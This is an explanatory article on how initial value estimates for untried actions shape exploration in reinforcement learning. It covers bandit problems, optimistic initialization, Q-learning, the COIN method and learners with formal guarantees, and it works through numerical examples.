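# Optimistic and Pessimistic Initial Value Estimates for Unvisited States

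## Why a learner needs a number for what it has never tried

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical signal. Many methods keep a running estimate of each action's value and use those estimates to choose actions. The program has no experience with an action it has never taken, so its estimate for that action has to start from a number set in advance, called the initial value. A high initial value can lead the program to try the action, while a low one can keep it from doing so, possibly forever. Programmers sometimes choose these numbers carefully and sometimes set them all to zero. Animals and people also approach some unfamiliar things and avoid others before they have any experience of them, which raises the question of whether they too have something like initial values.

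### One state: the bandit problem

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, describe a learner that interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the learner observes its state (the situation it is in) and picks an action, then receives a numerical reward and observes the next state. In one example, a robot collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can it collects and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

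A reward evaluates only the action the learner took. Unlike a pupil whose teacher supplies the right answer after a mistake, a learner that receives a reward of 8 knows only that this action produced 8 this time. It has to try another action to find out whether that one would have produced 12.

The difficulty is easiest to see when there is only one state. In the bandit problem (a "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine), the learner repeatedly chooses from the same row of levers. Each lever pays out at random around a fixed average, called its true value, and the learner tries to collect as much as possible over, say, 1,000 pulls. *Multi-arm Bandits*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, gives an example with four levers. The first always pays 8. The second pays 100 with a probability of 12% and otherwise nothing, so its true value is 12. The third pays anything between −10 and 35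 with equal probability, so its true value is 12.5. The fourth pays 0 a third of the time, 20 a third of the time and something from 8 to 18 the rest of the time, so its true value is 11. Anyone who knew these averages would pull the third lever every time. The learner sees only individual payouts, which can be very misleading. For example, ten pulls of the second lever in a row will all pay nothing 28% of the time.

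The learner keeps a value estimate, written Q, for each lever. The obvious estimate is the average reward from that lever so far. For a lever the learner has never pulled, that formula divides zero by zero, so Sutton and Barto instead use "some default value, such as 0".

A program can keep such an estimate up to date without storing the old rewards. After each pull it adjusts the estimate for that lever:

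Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward just received, and the term in brackets is the error, which is the reward minus the learner's current estimate. The step size α, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of that error that each update removes. With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, three pulls of the lever that always gives a reward of 8 raise its estimate to 0.8, 1.52 and then 2.17.

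The choice of α determines how long the initial value affects the estimate. If the learner sets α to 1 on a lever's first pull, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on, the rule reproduces the plain average, and the first reward completely replaces the initial value. If α stays constant, the initial value keeps a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ after n pulls. At α = 0.1, that is about 35% after ten pulls and 0.5% after fifty. Constant step sizes are still common because they give recent rewards more weight, which helps when the payouts drift.

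The n in that formula counts pulls of one particular lever. If the learner has never pulled a lever, that lever's n is 0 and its initial value has a weight of 1, so its estimate equals the initial value no matter how often the learner pulls the other levers.

### Greedy choice, and a little randomness

The simplest rule is greedy choice, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate and breaks ties arbitrarily. A greedy learner exploits what it has learned so far. Exploring means taking an action that looks worse in order to improve its estimate. No single pull can do both, yet a learner that neglects either one does badly, a conflict the McGill University slides summarize as "You can't do both, but you need to do both". Exploring lowers reward now and may raise it later, so its value depends on how many pulls remain. Finding the best lever on pull 20 of 1,000 is worth a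 lot because 980 pulls remain in which to use it, while finding it on the last pull is worth almost nothing.

Epsilon-greedy choice is the usual simple compromise between exploring and exploiting. The learner picks an action at random from the whole set with a small probability ε, and otherwise chooses greedily. Sutton and Barto compared greedy and epsilon-greedy choice on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems with ten levers each, over 1,000 pulls. They drew the levers' true values from a bell curve centered on 0 with a variance of 1, added noise of the same variance to every payout, and started all estimates at 0. The purely greedy learner earned about 1 per pull, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. It settled on the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best lever were disappointing, so it stopped trying that lever.

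The learner with ε = 0.1 usually found the best lever sooner, but it could never pull that lever more than 91% of the time, because 90% of its choices are greedy and one in ten of its random draws also hits the best lever. With ε = 0.01, the learner improved more slowly but would overtake the first in the long run. The textbook section *Exploration and Exploitation* also points out that an epsilon-greedy learner treats all actions alike except the one it currently rates highest, so its random draws pick actions that look hopeless as often as close contenders.

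### Many states: discounting and bootstrapping

Most tasks have more than one state, so an action affects which state comes next as well as the immediate reward. If the robot keeps searching with a low battery, it may pick up another can, but it may also end up stranded. The value estimate therefore becomes Q(s,a), the learner's current guess of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. The true value is the total reward the learner would collect on average if it took a in s and acted optimally from then on.

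Total future reward can be infinite if the rewards never end. The standard solution is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. If a task is certain to end, such as a trip through a maze that ends when the learner gets out, γ can be 1, and the total is the ordinary sum of the rewards.

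The best-known rule for learning these estimates is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1989. After each step the learner makes this update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the state the learner has just reached, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. As in the bandit rule, the learner multiplies the error by the step size and adds the result to the old estimate. But the target is now the payout r plus the discounted max Q(s′,a′), instead of r alone. If the step ended the task, the second term is zero because nothing follows.

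The learner thus corrects one estimate using another, without waiting for the final outcome, which is called bootstrapping. Sutton and Barto give the example of a commuter who expects a 30-minute drive home but, 25 minutes in, is stuck in traffic and expects to need another 25 minutes. The commuter can immediately raise the estimate for the whole trip to 50 minutes. The new estimate rests partly on a guess about the remaining time, but it is probably still better than the old one.

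Suppose the can-collecting robot is low on charge and goes to recharge, which gives no reward but leads to the high-charge state. If the highest action-value estimate in that state is 4, then with γ = 0.9 the target is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and with α = 0.5 the estimate for recharging rises from 0 to 1.8. That makes sense if the robot learned the 4 from experience. But if it has never acted in the high-charge state, the 4 is an initial value, and the robot has moved its estimate for recharging halfway toward a target based on an untested number.

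In the long run, the initial values need not matter. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true optimal values with probability 1 from any initial values, provided the learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, continues to sample all actions in all states, and uses step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. The sampling condition matters most here, because greedy choice does not ensure it. A greedy learner chooses actions by their estimates, and for untried actions those estimates are the initial values. The theorem leaves open what happens to a learner that does not keep trying every action.

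### The first choice in a new place

Consider a learner that arrives in a state for the first time. It has taken none of the actions there, so no update has touched their entries in its table, and every number it can compare is an initial value. If the numbers are all equal, greedy choice amounts to an arbitrary pick. If one is higher than the rest, the learner takes that action, and nothing about the actual state has entered into the decision. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 does the same nine times out of ten. (A neural network in place of the table blurs the picture, since training on one state also shifts the estimates for others.)

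Initial estimates also affect choices after the first. With the same four levers and α = 0.5, a learner might begin by pulling the first lever, which pays 8. If every estimate started at 0, the first lever's estimate rises to 4 while the others stay at 0, so a greedy learner pulls the first lever again. If every estimate started at 20, the same payout lowers the first lever's estimate to 14 while the others stay at 20, so a greedy learner tries one of the others next.

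### Above or below the truth

An initial value is optimistic if it is above the action's true value and pessimistic if it is below, whatever its sign. An initial value of 0 can therefore be either, which is easy to miss because 0 looks neutral.

In mazes and similar tasks, designers often give the learner a reward of −1 for every step until it gets out, so that faster escapes earn a higher total. All true values are then negative, which makes an initial estimate of 0 optimistic. Sutton and Barto describe a small grid with a crosswind in which every step has a reward of −1, there is no discounting, and the shortest route from start to goal takes 15 steps. The true value of the best first move is therefore −15. They start all estimates at 0, which is too high by 15 for that move and by more for every worse one.

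If a learner balancing a pole on a moving cart earns 1 for every step the pole stays up, the true values are positive, reaching 100 for a learner that never drops the pole when γ = 0.99. An initial estimate of 0 is therefore pessimistic, and so is an estimate of 50 for any action that keeps the pole up forever. With the same γ, an initial estimate of −50 would be optimistic in a task that gives a reward of −1 on every step forever, because the true value is −100.

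An initial value of zero can be pessimistic or optimistic for the same task, depending on how the rewards are defined. In Sutton and Barto's second version of pole balancing, the learner gets −1 when the pole falls and 0 at all other times. Good balancing still earns the most, but the true values are now slightly negative, so zero is optimistic where it was pessimistic in the first version. The designer's choice of reward scale therefore affects how much the learner explores, without making this obvious.

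The same initial value can also be optimistic for some actions and pessimistic for others. If all four levers start at 10, the estimate is too high for the first, whose true value is 8, and too low for the other three. On the ten-lever problems, where true values scatter evenly around 0, an initial value of 0 is too high for about half the levers and too low for the rest. An initial value of +5, which Sutton and Barto call "wildly optimistic", is too high for practically all of them.

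An initial value is optimistic or pessimistic relative to the true value, which the learner does not know. A greedy learner chooses by comparing its current estimates, so an optimistic initial value leads it to try a lever only if that value is higher than its estimates for the other levers. For example, if a lever worth 8 starts at 9, the learner will ignore it as long as its estimate for another lever is 12. It will try a lever worth 12.5 that starts at 10, even though that initial value is pessimistic, if all its other estimates have fallen to 8.

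In the study of animal behavior, neophobia means hesitating to approach something, or avoiding it, because it is new. Researchers commonly measure it as the time an animal takes to approach an unfamiliar object, or food placed beside one. Neophobia resembles the effect of a low initial value in both the behavior and its drawback. Miller, Šlipogor and colleagues (2025) note in *A large-scale study across the avian clade identifies ecological drivers of neophobia* that wariness of novelty can protect an animal from danger but can also keep it from new food or nesting sites. An animal that stays away does not find out whether it avoided a danger or missed a benefit. But Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026) argue in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* that animals never perceive anything as completely new, because the brain immediately places each stimulus by its resemblance to past experience.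 If they are right, an animal's equivalent of an initial value would vary with what each unfamiliar thing resembles, unlike a table that starts every value at zero.

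## How high initial values make a greedy learner explore

A greedy learner explores if all its value estimates start too high. It takes the action with the highest estimate, the reward is lower than estimated, and the update lowers that estimate. Some action it has tried less often now has the highest estimate, so the learner takes that one next. Sutton and Barto call this technique optimistic initial values and trace its use in reinforcement learning to work Sutton published in 1996.

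### Two actions, step by step

Suppose action A always pays 0.1 and action B always pays 1. Both estimates start at 2, the step size α is 0.5, and the learner happens to pick A first.

| Pull | Action | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.125 |
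| 5 | B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.0625 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1.05 | 1.03125 |
| 7 | A | 0.1 | 0.575 | 1.03125 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0.575 | 1.015625 |

B is the better action, but its initial estimate of 2 was also too high, so its estimate falls too. After five pulls of B, it is slightly below A's, and the learner returns to A. The second pull of A lowers A's estimate to 0.575. B's estimate keeps approaching 1 from above, so the learner chooses B from then on. The two pulls of A earned 1.8 less reward than two pulls of B would have. Had both estimates started at 0, the first pull of A would have put A ahead, and the learner would never have tried B.

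The learner stopped choosing A only after A's estimate fell below 1, B's true value. *Greedy Strategies*, a section of a survey of the field, describes the general heuristic, "optimism in the face of uncertainty", in similar terms. The learner still chooses greedily, but it starts with such favorable beliefs about every action that it needs strong negative evidence to rule one out.

### How fast the initial value fades

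How much evidence the learner needs depends on the step size. To see where the initial value's weight of (1 − α)ⁿ comes from, rewrite the update rule as

Q ← (1 − α)Q + αr

so each update multiplies whatever remains of the initial value by 1 − α. After n visits with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the estimate is

Qₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ Q0 + α[rₙ + (1 − α)rₙ₋₁ + … + (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ r₁]

All the weights, including the one on Q0, add up to 1. After B's five visits in the example, the initial value has a weight of 1/32 and the rewards have a combined weight of 31/32, so the estimate is 2/32 + 31/32 = 1.03125, as in the table.

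If an action always pays the same amount q, the formula reduces to q + (1 − α)ⁿ(Q0 − q). The excess over the truth shrinks by the same fraction at every visit. If the best action pays q\*, the learner abandons a worse action for good at the first n for which

(1 − α)ⁿ(Q0 − q) < q\* − q

For A, the excess is 1.9 and the gap to B is 0.9, so two visits are enough at α = 0.5, while eight are needed at α = 0.1. A smaller step size thus produces more exploration from the same initial value.

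With plain averaging, the first reward replaces the initial value, so A would drop to 0.1 and B to 1 after one pull each, and the learner would stop exploring.

That is ideal when payouts never vary. When they are noisy, one sample per action gives little information about its average payout. *K-Armed Bandit Experiments Part 2*, an online notebook that repeats the textbook's experiments with 500 runs of 2,000 pulls, compared eight combinations of initial value, step size and ε. With a constant α of 0.1 and levers whose payout distributions stayed fixed, the greedy learner that started at 5 did best. With plain averaging, starting at 5 instead of 0 made little difference.

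Sutton and Barto also give a way to keep a constant step size's emphasis on recent rewards while removing the influence of the initial value. It replaces α on the nth visit with

βₙ = α/ōₙ, where ōₙ = ōₙ₋₁ + α(1 − ōₙ₋₁) and ō₀ = 0

The quantity ōₙ equals 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, the total weight that the ordinary rule puts on real rewards. Dividing by it scales those weights up until they add to 1, leaving no weight on Q0. With α = 0.1, the step sizes run 1, 0.53, 0.37 and so on down toward 0.1. Because the first step size is 1, the first reward erases the initial value, exactly as under plain averaging. This is useful to someone who regards the initial value as a source of error. But the term that causes the bias also causes the exploration, so removing it removes nearly all of the exploration that a high initial value would have produced. The initial value no longer brings the learner back to an action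 whose first reward was poor.

### The ten-armed test

Sutton and Barto tried optimistic initial values on their 2,000 random ten-lever problems, again over 1,000 pulls. One learner was greedy and started every estimate at +5. The other was epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and started every estimate at 0. Both used a constant α of 0.1. The optimistic learner picked the best lever less often at first, but later overtook the epsilon-greedy learner. By the end it chose the best lever roughly 85% of the time, compared with somewhat under 80% for the other.

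The optimistic learner's curve has a sharp, brief spike near the start, which Sutton and Barto ask their readers to explain. The first pull of a lever moves its estimate from 5 to 4.5 plus a tenth of the payout. Only a payout above 5 could keep that lever's estimate the highest, and such payouts almost never happen on these problems, so the learner spends its first ten pulls trying each lever once. One of those ten pulls is therefore on the best lever. On pull 11 it chooses the lever with the highest first payout. *Multi-armed Bandits*, a set of online study notes on the textbook, reports 5,000 reruns of the test, in which this was the best lever over 40% of the time.

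The learner then leaves that lever, even if the second payout is good. Suppose the lever paid 2 the first time, so its estimate is 4.7. If it pays 2 again, its estimate falls to 4.43, which is lower than the estimate of any lever with a single payout above −0.7. So the learner tries the other levers again, roughly from the highest first payout to the lowest. In the notes, a second spike appears around pull 22, smaller and more spread out because by then the noise has made the timing differ between runs.

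If the best lever has its average value of 1.55 and we ignore noise, the formula above implies that the learner must pull a lever worth 0 twelve times before dropping it for good, and a lever worth 1 nineteen times. On a typical problem, the nine worse levers take up about a hundred pulls in total, which is why the optimistic learner starts badly. Unlike a learner that explores at random, it spends more of those pulls on the levers close to the best, which need more evidence to tell apart.

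After that, the optimistic learner has stopped exploring almost entirely, while the epsilon-greedy learner still makes one choice in ten at random. *Multi-armed Bandits* estimates that even if it knew every lever's true average reward, a learner with ε = 0.1 would average only about 1.40 per pull instead of 1.55, because a random lever on these problems gives a reward of 0 on average.

The optimistic learner still falls well short of 100%, partly because its estimates never settle with a constant step size. According to the notes, the mean squared error of such an estimate stays above α/(2 − α) times the variance of the payouts. At α = 0.1 and a variance of 1, an estimate is typically off by about 0.23, even after thousands of pulls, so the learner cannot reliably tell apart two levers of nearly equal value.

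*Programming Assignment #1*, a student's replication for a university course, illustrates this with two hand-picked problems. In the first, the best two levers were worth 0.383 and 0.361, and the optimistic learner chose the best one only about half the time. In the second, the best lever was worth 3.189 and the next best 1.506, and the learner almost always chose the best one after a few dozen pulls. The 50% figure makes the learner's performance on the first problem look much worse than it is, because choosing the second-best lever instead of the best loses only 0.022 per pull.

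The student also tested whether adding random choices helps an optimistic learner, and found that ε > 0 lowered the reward on both problems. Two problems are not much evidence, but the result makes sense for levers that never change, because once the learner has found the best lever, a random pull can only lower its reward. Random pulls could help a learner that had settled on a clearly worse lever after a run of bad luck, but neither problem was of that kind.

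### Where a high start fails

Sutton and Barto call optimistic initial values "a simple trick" that can work quite well on problems that don't change, but they do not recommend it as a general method of exploration. Their main objection is that the drive to explore is temporary. In the two-action example, suppose A starts giving a reward of 5 after the learner has settled on B. The learner's estimate for A is still 0.575, so it never pulls A again and keeps getting 1 per pull. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 would pull A about once every 20 steps. The first pull would raise its estimate for A from 0.575 to almost 2.8, and it would switch to A.

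Sutton and Barto write that "the beginning of time occurs only once," so a method that depends on the starting point can do little about later changes. They criticize plain averaging for the same reason, since it gives the earliest rewards as much weight as the latest. The *K-Armed Bandit* notebook, however, reports a test in which the levers' true values drifted and the best learner used plain averaging. That learner also combined initial estimates of 5 with ε = 0.1, as one might expect. The author found the success of plain averaging counterintuitive and did not explain it, so this one informal experiment is weak evidence.

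The designer also has to choose the initial value, and a safely high one makes the learner spend more pulls on bad actions. In the two-action example with α = 0.1, an initial value of 2 leads to eight pulls of A, an initial value of 20 leads to 30, and an initial value of 200 leads to 52. Every tenfold increase adds about 22 pulls for each bad action. Because this growth is slow, overshooting by a factor of two adds few pulls. But with ten actions and 1,000 pulls in total, 22 extra pulls per action take up about a fifth of the learner's time.

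Sutton and Barto compared the average reward over the first 1,000 pulls for different initial values. An intermediate value did best, and performance stayed good over roughly a tenfold range. They consider it an advantage that a user can build knowledge of the expected rewards into the initial values. Without that knowledge, a user may pick a value too low to produce any exploration.

In the same comparison, the best method overall was the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which attaches the optimism to a count of visits instead of the starting estimates. It chooses the action with the highest value of

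Q(a) + c√(ln t / N(a))

where t is the number of pulls so far, N(a) is the number of pulls of action a, and c sets the strength of the bonus. Pulling an action shrinks its bonus. The bonuses of all the other actions grow slowly in the meantime, so the learner eventually returns to every one of them. In exchange, it has to keep a count for every action, which becomes difficult in tasks with very many states.

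### Raising the estimates again

When a learner has used up its optimistic initial values, one possible remedy is to add more optimism. *Continual Optimistic Initialization for Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Dey, Ault and Sharon, 2024) proposes a method of this kind, called COIN. The learner uses ordinary Q-learning and always chooses greedily. Once the estimates along its preferred route have practically stopped changing, the program adds the same bonus b to every estimate in the table, and learning continues.

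Adding the same bonus b to all the estimates leaves their order unchanged, so it does not affect the learner's next choice. It affects later choices because the estimates for the actions the learner keeps taking fall back toward their true values, while the estimates for neglected actions keep the whole bonus. To make sure the neglected actions rank highest reasonably soon, Dey and colleagues set b slightly above the largest gap between the best and worst estimates in any state the learner currently reaches.

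In the two-action example, once the learner has settled on B, its estimates are 0.575 for A and practically 1 for B, a gap of 0.425. With a margin of 0.1, the value used in the paper's experiments, b is 0.525, and adding it raises the estimates to 1.1 for A and 1.525 for B. Three more pulls of B lower its estimate to about 1.07, so the learner tries A. If A still gives a reward of 0.1, its estimate drops to 0.6 and the learner returns to B. If A has started giving a reward of 5, its estimate rises to 3.05 and the learner switches to it.

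Dey and colleagues prove that, for learners that keep a table, COIN leads to unlimited visits to every action in every state. Each bonus raises the estimate for an ignored action by at least a fixed amount, while the estimate for the preferred action keeps returning to a value that cannot exceed some limit. After enough bonuses, the ignored action's estimate must overtake the preferred one's. Any positive bonus would work, and their choice of b only speeds up the process. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem requires unlimited visits, which greedy choice alone does not ensure. But the theorem also assumes that only the Q-learning update changes the estimates. COIN keeps raising them with bonuses as well, so the proof about visits does not by itself show that the estimates settle.

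Dey and colleagues designed a grid task to test COIN. The learner starts near the middle of a bridge and earns 10 for reaching the left end, 30 for reaching the right end, and −10 for stepping off. Any of these ends the attempt. The task is hard for learners that explore by random moves. On a bridge 15 columns long, the right end is at least eight moves away. Even if a learner has already learned the route, making a wrong move one time in ten means it completes eight moves without a mistake only 43% of the time. On a bridge of 31 columns, it completes the 16 moves needed without a mistake only 19% of the time.

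On the 15-column bridge, when every move worked as intended, every method except epsilon-greedy choice, including one-off optimism, found the better end within 6,000 attempts. When the learner had a 1% chance of slipping at each move, one-off optimism failed as training went on, because an unlucky slip can make the learner permanently avoid a good action. COIN still succeeded. Results on the 31-column bridge were similar.

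In the last version, on a bridge seven columns long, a new path to a reward of 40 appeared after 5,000 attempts. Only COIN found it. Epsilon-greedy choice and UCB were among the methods that failed. Both would in principle try everything again eventually, so the experiment shows only that they were too slow to find the path during the test.

Each comparison is based on five runs of a task designed to expose the weaknesses of the older methods. The researchers added the bonus every 2,000 or 4,000 attempts to make its effects easy to see in the plots, instead of waiting for the estimates to settle as the algorithm prescribes. Performance drops sharply after each bonus because the learner retries actions it had already rejected. A learner that uses COIN has these drops repeatedly, even in a task that never changes.

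Adding b to every estimate is easy in a table but impractical in a neural network, which does not store each estimate separately. For networks, Dey and colleagues instead subtract a constant from every reward. In a task that never ends, subtracting b from each reward lowers every true value by b/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.01 per step lowers them all by 1. The existing estimates are then too high by that amount, and the learner explores again.

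In a task that can end early, however, the subtraction penalizes every step, so it lowers the value of long attempts more than that of short ones and could change which behavior is best.

Dey and colleagues tested this version on six standard benchmarks, including pole balancing and a simulated moon landing. They compared it with epsilon-greedy, one-off optimism and Boltzmann exploration, which picks actions at random but favors those with higher estimates. It learned faster than all three on four of the benchmarks and about as fast as the best of them on the other two, again over five runs each. They suspect that it did well where rewards are rare because it favors actions the learner has seldom tried, but they did not test this explanation.

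## How optimism spreads through a task with many states

In a bandit problem, the learner can try any action at any time. In a task with many states, an untried action may be ten steps away, and bootstrapping leads the learner to it. The Q-learning target for an action includes the highest estimate in the next state. If that state still has an untried action with a high initial value, the action that leads there gets a high estimate too. The same thing happens one step further back, with a slightly smaller number because of the discount factor. The estimates then rise toward the state with the untried action, and a greedy learner follows them.

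Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) separate two effects of high initial estimates in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*. High estimates at the moment of choice make the learner try new actions in its current state. High estimates in the bootstrapped target make it return to states with untried actions. Once it has tried every action in a state and found them all worse than estimated, the highest estimate there falls. The estimates for actions leading to that state then fall as the learner takes them again.

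### The combination lock

A simple example is a row of states with two actions in each. "Forward" moves the learner to the next state, and "return" sends it back to the start. Moving forward from the last state opens a lock, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. No other move gives a reward.

A learner that flips a coin at every step has to get heads several times in a row. If getting k heads in a row takes E flips on average, getting k + 1 takes 2E + 2, because after those E flips the learner needs one more and half the time has to start over. One head takes 2 flips on average, so two in a row take 6, three take 14, and ten take 2,046.

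A greedy learner that starts all its estimates at 0 does no better. Until it opens the lock, every target is 0 + γ × 0 = 0, so its estimates stay at 0 and its actions stay tied. If it breaks ties at random, it chooses each action with equal probability. If it breaks them in favor of returning, it never leaves the first state.

Now start all the estimates at 1, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9, and keep the unhelpful rule that ties go to "return". With three states, the learner opens the lock in ten steps:

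| Step | State | Action | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | return | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | forward | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2 | return | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | return | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | forward | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2 | forward | 0.9 |
| 7 | 3 | return | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1 | forward | 0.81 |
| 9 | 2 | forward | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3 | forward | 1 |

The spread is visible at step 5, when the learner is back at the start, where "forward" has an estimate of 0.9 and "return" has 0.81. The 0.9 is the discounted initial value of moving forward from state 2, which the learner has never done, so the learner goes back to state 2 and moves forward. By the end of step 9, the forward estimates in the three states are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, rising toward the only untried action.

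Those three numbers are also the true values, because the last action pays exactly its initial value. On its second attempt, the learner wastes one step on a tie in the first state, and from the third attempt on it always goes straight through. With ten states, a learner following the same rules first opens the lock after 90 steps, while the coin-flipper takes 2,046 on average.

### How high is high enough

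An initial value of 1 was sufficient because the lock pays only once. For a task that may pay at every step, suppose that no single reward exceeds Rmax, which is at least 0. Then no total can exceed

Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + … = Rmax / (1 − γ)

If V is the sum, everything after its first term equals γV, so V = Rmax + γV, and solving for V gives the formula. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, this ceiling is 10. If a learner starts all its estimates at the ceiling, no initial estimate can be pessimistic. No update can raise an estimate above the ceiling, since the largest possible target is Rmax + γRmax/(1 − γ), which equals the ceiling.

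If actions always have the same outcome, the estimates also never fall below the true values. Each target is the actual reward plus the discounted estimate of the next state, so it can't be too low unless that estimate is.

The ceiling can be far above anything the task offers, and the learner then needs extra time to lower its estimates. If the estimates in the three-state lock start at 10 instead of 1, the first ten steps are the same, and all the estimates before step 10 are ten times larger. But opening the lock then lowers the last forward estimate from 10 to 1, while the estimate for "return" in the same state is still 8.1. The learner therefore chooses "return" over the only reward in the task, and takes dozens of steps to lower the other estimates before it goes forward again.

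When outcomes vary, starting at the ceiling may not be enough, because a greedy learner can still abandon a good action after a few unlucky results. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2001 that greedy Q-learning still reaches a nearly optimal policy if the initial values are sufficiently large. With a constant step size α and rewards that are never negative, the weight formula implies that an estimate after n visits is at least (1 − α)ⁿQ0. To guarantee that the estimate stays at or above a ceiling of 10 through 20 visits at α = 0.1, Q0 has to be about 82. For 50 visits it has to be about 1,940, and for 100 visits about 376,000. The learner then has to remove this excess before its estimates are useful.

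Lim and DeJong (2005), in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, leave the initial values at any optimistic level and shrink the step size instead. They prove that, after any given update, no estimate is more than ε below its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α ≤ 2ε²(1 − γ)² / (Vmax² ln(2/δ))

where Vmax is the ceiling and ε is a tolerated error, unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy choice. With a ceiling of 10, γ = 0.9, a tolerated error of 1 and δ = 5%, the formula gives a step size of about 0.00005. At that rate, the learner needs about 13,000 visits to an action to halve the weight of its initial value. Lim and DeJong used 0.05 in their own experiments. Their proof also covers only how far estimates can fall below the truth, so it puts no limit on how long learning takes.

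### Exponential or polynomial time

By the mid-1990s, researchers had concluded that Q-learning without prior knowledge could take exponentially long to find a goal, even when every action has a fixed outcome. The coin-flipper's step count, for example, roughly doubles with each added state. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, traced the difficulty to how researchers had set up the problem. They proved that the time becomes polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states, if the designer either penalizes the learner for every action or changes the initial values.

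The lock shows why the two remedies are alike. If the learner receives −1 per step, with no discounting and initial values of 0, its estimate is −k wherever the earlier table has 0.9ᵏ. The actions rank in the same order, with the same ties, so the learner takes the same ten steps. As with pole balancing, whether 0 is optimistic depends on the rewards, and here it is optimistic only because each step gives −1.

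An earlier paper, *Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993), reports the limit for the version that penalizes each step. With n states and fixed outcomes, Q-learning reaches a goal in a number of steps that grows at most as n³. The paper also describes a row of states that no method is guaranteed to cross faster than this. Each state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. An unlucky learner tries all the backward actions first, which can take n³/6 − n/6 steps, or 165 for ten states and 166,650 for a hundred.

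No method that starts without information can improve on cubic growth in the number of steps in the worst case over all tasks, but a method can do better in particular tasks. Q-learning spends steps in states it has already explored because it updates only one estimate per step and keeps no record of where actions lead. Koenig and Simmons compared it with a method that tries new actions in the same order but builds a map and takes the shortest known route to the next one. In a small example with six states, the map saves two steps out of 21. In another family of tasks, the savings grow with the number of states. With 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps or more, while the method with a map never needs more than 3,974.

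These results assume fixed outcomes. Lim and DeJong tested locks in which the right action sometimes fails, using random initial values above the true ones, random initial values below them, and zeros. In their first task, a single end state pays 10. The low nonzero values did best, ahead of the optimistic ones, while zeros did no better than choosing at random. Lim and DeJong explain that the optimistic estimates had much further to fall. The low values, though all below the true ones, could still drive exploration in this task because every unrewarded visit reduced them, which made untried actions look better than tried ones.

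The second task has an end state on each side, one with a reward of 10 that is hard to reach and one with a reward of 1 that is easy to reach. Both pessimistic learners quickly settled on the easy one and stayed with it for an extremely long time, even though they chose randomly one time in ten. Choosing purely at random worked better because it cannot get stuck. Optimistic initial values worked far better than either, and their advantage grew exponentially with the number of states. The two tasks suggest that moderately low initial values are harmless when there is only one reward to find, but very damaging when a small reward does not lead toward a better one.

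### Methods with guarantees

A method can guarantee fast learning when outcomes are random only if it keeps its estimates high long enough to average out bad luck. Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-max, from the early 2000s, does this with a model, a record of how often each action led to each state and what reward followed. Until the learner has taken an action in a given state a set number of times, R-max treats that action as unknown and plans as though it led to the highest possible reward forever. After that, it uses the recorded averages. The best plan under these assumptions either earns a nearly optimal reward or takes the learner to an action that is still unknown.

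An initial value in R-max is therefore an assumption that the learner keeps until it has enough data, then drops all at once. However, Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006) point out in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that the size of R-max's model can grow with the square of the number of states, while a Q-learning table grows only in proportion to that number.

Delayed Q-learning has a similar guarantee without using a model. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, starts every estimate at the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), and always chooses greedily. After collecting m new samples of an action, it averages their targets and adds a small margin ε₁. It adopts the result only if this lowers the old estimate by at least ε₁, so estimates can only go down.

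The proof that the estimates stay optimistic is by induction on the updates. All estimates start at or above the true values. If this still holds before an update, then each sampled target is, on average, at least the true value of the action. With m large enough, the average of the samples is very unlikely to be more than ε₁ below that value, so adding the margin very likely keeps the new estimate at or above it.

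Learning is guaranteed to be fast because an estimate that starts at 1/(1 − γ), never goes below 0 and drops by at least ε₁ each time can drop at most 1/((1 − γ)ε₁) times. If the estimates the learner is likely to encounter are all optimistic and agree closely with one another, its greedy choices are nearly optimal. If they disagree, the learner will soon encounter a disagreement and lower an estimate, which can happen only a limited number of times.

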